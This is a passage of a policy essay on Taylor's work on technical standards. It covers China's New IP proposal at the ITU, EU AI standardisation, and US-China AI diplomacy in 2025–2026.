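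Taylor's comment to the *Financial Times* came a month after the column, in response to a speech by Jeremy Fleming of GCHQ. Fleming warned that China might come to control the "global operating system" and named AI, synthetic biology and genetics among the contested technologies, as Cyprus Mail's *UK cyber spy chief* (2021) reported. Brogan, in *GCHQ Director*, quoted Fleming's concern about "players who don't share our values or follow the rules". According to the summary she posted on her firm's site, Taylor replied that Britain needed to move beyond a pure containment strategy with China on technology. The word "pure" leaves room for some containment. The summary doesn't cover what else Britain should do, but her work on technical standards gives a fairly detailed idea.

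### New IP and the power of standards

Today's internet mainly carries packets of data to an address, and it can do this without identifying who sent them or what they contain. Huawei presented a different design to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 2018, and Chinese delegations later promoted it as New IP. In *Technical Standards and Human Rights*, a Chatham House chapter drafted in 2021 and published in 2022, Caeiro, Jones and Taylor described New IP as an attempt to build an alternative internet with "an authoritarian flair".

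Under New IP, users, devices and pieces of content would have permanent identifiers. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, would log activity as devices connected. Whoever ran it could trace what a person had done online, and a "shut off" protocol could signal the network to drop that person's data or disconnect the device. Much of the chapter's account is inferred from presentations, and Pollock and Taylor admitted that the proposals lacked technical specifics.

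China chose the ITU over the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers, mostly from companies, write the internet's protocols in the open. Caeiro and colleagues thought it did so because only governments have the final say at the ITU, and because World Trade Organization rules favour products built to ITU standards. Pollock and Taylor went further and wrote that those rules make it unlawful to ban such products. That is too strong, since Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment on security grounds even though it followed international standards. The trade rules still help exporters, especially in countries that don't want to ban their products.

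The chapter is about the internet but touches on AI. Delegations raised work related to New IP in several ITU study groups under other labels, including AI. Chinese companies also sought standards for face-recognition software that they said could identify ethnic or religious minorities. A standard could make that software easier to sell abroad, and human rights groups might not hear of the standard until engineers had agreed on its text.

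Her most direct work on AI rules is *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a paper she co-wrote on the European Union's draft AI law. The draft sets general requirements for risky AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that meets the official European standards can presume it has met the corresponding legal requirements, so the people who write those standards decide much of what the law requires in practice. The paper is about European law rather than China, but read with the New IP chapter, it suggests that shared AI rules will depend heavily on committees that few politicians follow.

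### Letting Beijing into the room

The obvious objection to engagement is that China will use it to write the rules. Clingendael's *The strategic reach of technical standards* describes Chinese technology companies and industry groups as advancing policy for the state. Pollock and Taylor themselves supplied some of the best evidence for the objection. In April 2021, China held more than 30% of the 66 chair and vice-chair posts they counted at the ITU, compared with 7.6% for the United States and 6.1% for Britain. Long-serving participants told them that Chinese delegates swamped working groups with documents and resubmitted proposals that others had rejected.

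They answered that China had filled places others had left empty. Western companies had cut their spending on standards work after the 2008 financial crash, while a 2018 Chinese law encouraged companies to take part. They wanted democracies to return without turning every technical question into a contest between blocs. For Taylor, engagement also includes opposing some proposals. In their chapter, Taylor, Caeiro and Jones urged like-minded governments to keep opposing New IP. They also recommended adding human rights experts to national delegations and suggested changing trade rules so that they would not protect technology for mass rights violations. Another recommendation was for national standards hubs, and Taylor's firm later evaluated Britain's hub for AI.

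The history of New IP so far supports her view. European governments, internet engineers and industry groups filed objections at the ITU, which they could do because they took part in its work. The ITU had not adopted the proposal by September 2025, although DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025) warned that it lingered in study groups. A Western government can also win there when it makes the effort to compete. In 2022 the American candidate to lead the ITU beat a Russian rival by 139 votes to 25 and replaced a Chinese secretary-general.

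The danger may also have been smaller than Taylor thought. The Internet Governance Project's *About That Chinese Reinvention of the Internet* (2020) called the alarm a "mini panic" and blamed it on a publicity effort by Taylor's firm. The accusation about motives is hard to judge, but the article makes a good technical point. Networks gain so much from compatibility that even IP version 6, an agreed upgrade about twenty years old, had not replaced version 4, and a design that broke compatibility would have a much harder time. Caeiro and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that China could use New IP at home and export it to countries that already had Chinese equipment, where it might need only a software update.

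AI standards don't have the same protection. A government can adopt a weak rule on face recognition without cutting itself off from the world's networks. The consensus rules of international standards bodies prevent any one country from dictating terms, according to *Geopolitics of AI technical standards will heat up* (2024), but only if other countries attend and object. *Strategic technology competition revisited* argues that rivalry with the United States has limited China's chances of winning support for its AI standards, but that America's recent turn away from a rules-based order gives China new openings. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration on inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain refused.

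### The diplomacy of 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi said at a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he said China would work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) saw the conference as part of a soft-power competition with the United States, in which Xi presented China as a collaborator.

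Taylor has no known comment on the organisation, and her work supports arguments both for and against engaging with it. Its audience includes some of the developing countries where she and her co-authors expected China to sell New IP, and a boycott would leave democracies absent from another international body. But when democracies opposed New IP at the ITU, they had allies and established procedures there. They would start with less influence in a body that Beijing founded, and their presence would make it look more representative. Her case for engagement is stronger for existing standards bodies than for this one.

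Washington and Beijing have also started talking directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. If Beijing confirms it, the agreement Bessent described would go much further than Biden and Xi's public agreement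 in 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In the same month, Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Restricting China's access to chips while talking to it about accidents resembles the middle way, though with more containment than Taylor wanted. The talks don't depend on her argument about trade. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, but they set up a hotline in 1963 and later limited their nuclear missiles because both feared a war that neither could win. Washington and Beijing could agree on military AI for similar reasons, even if China stopped buying American chips.
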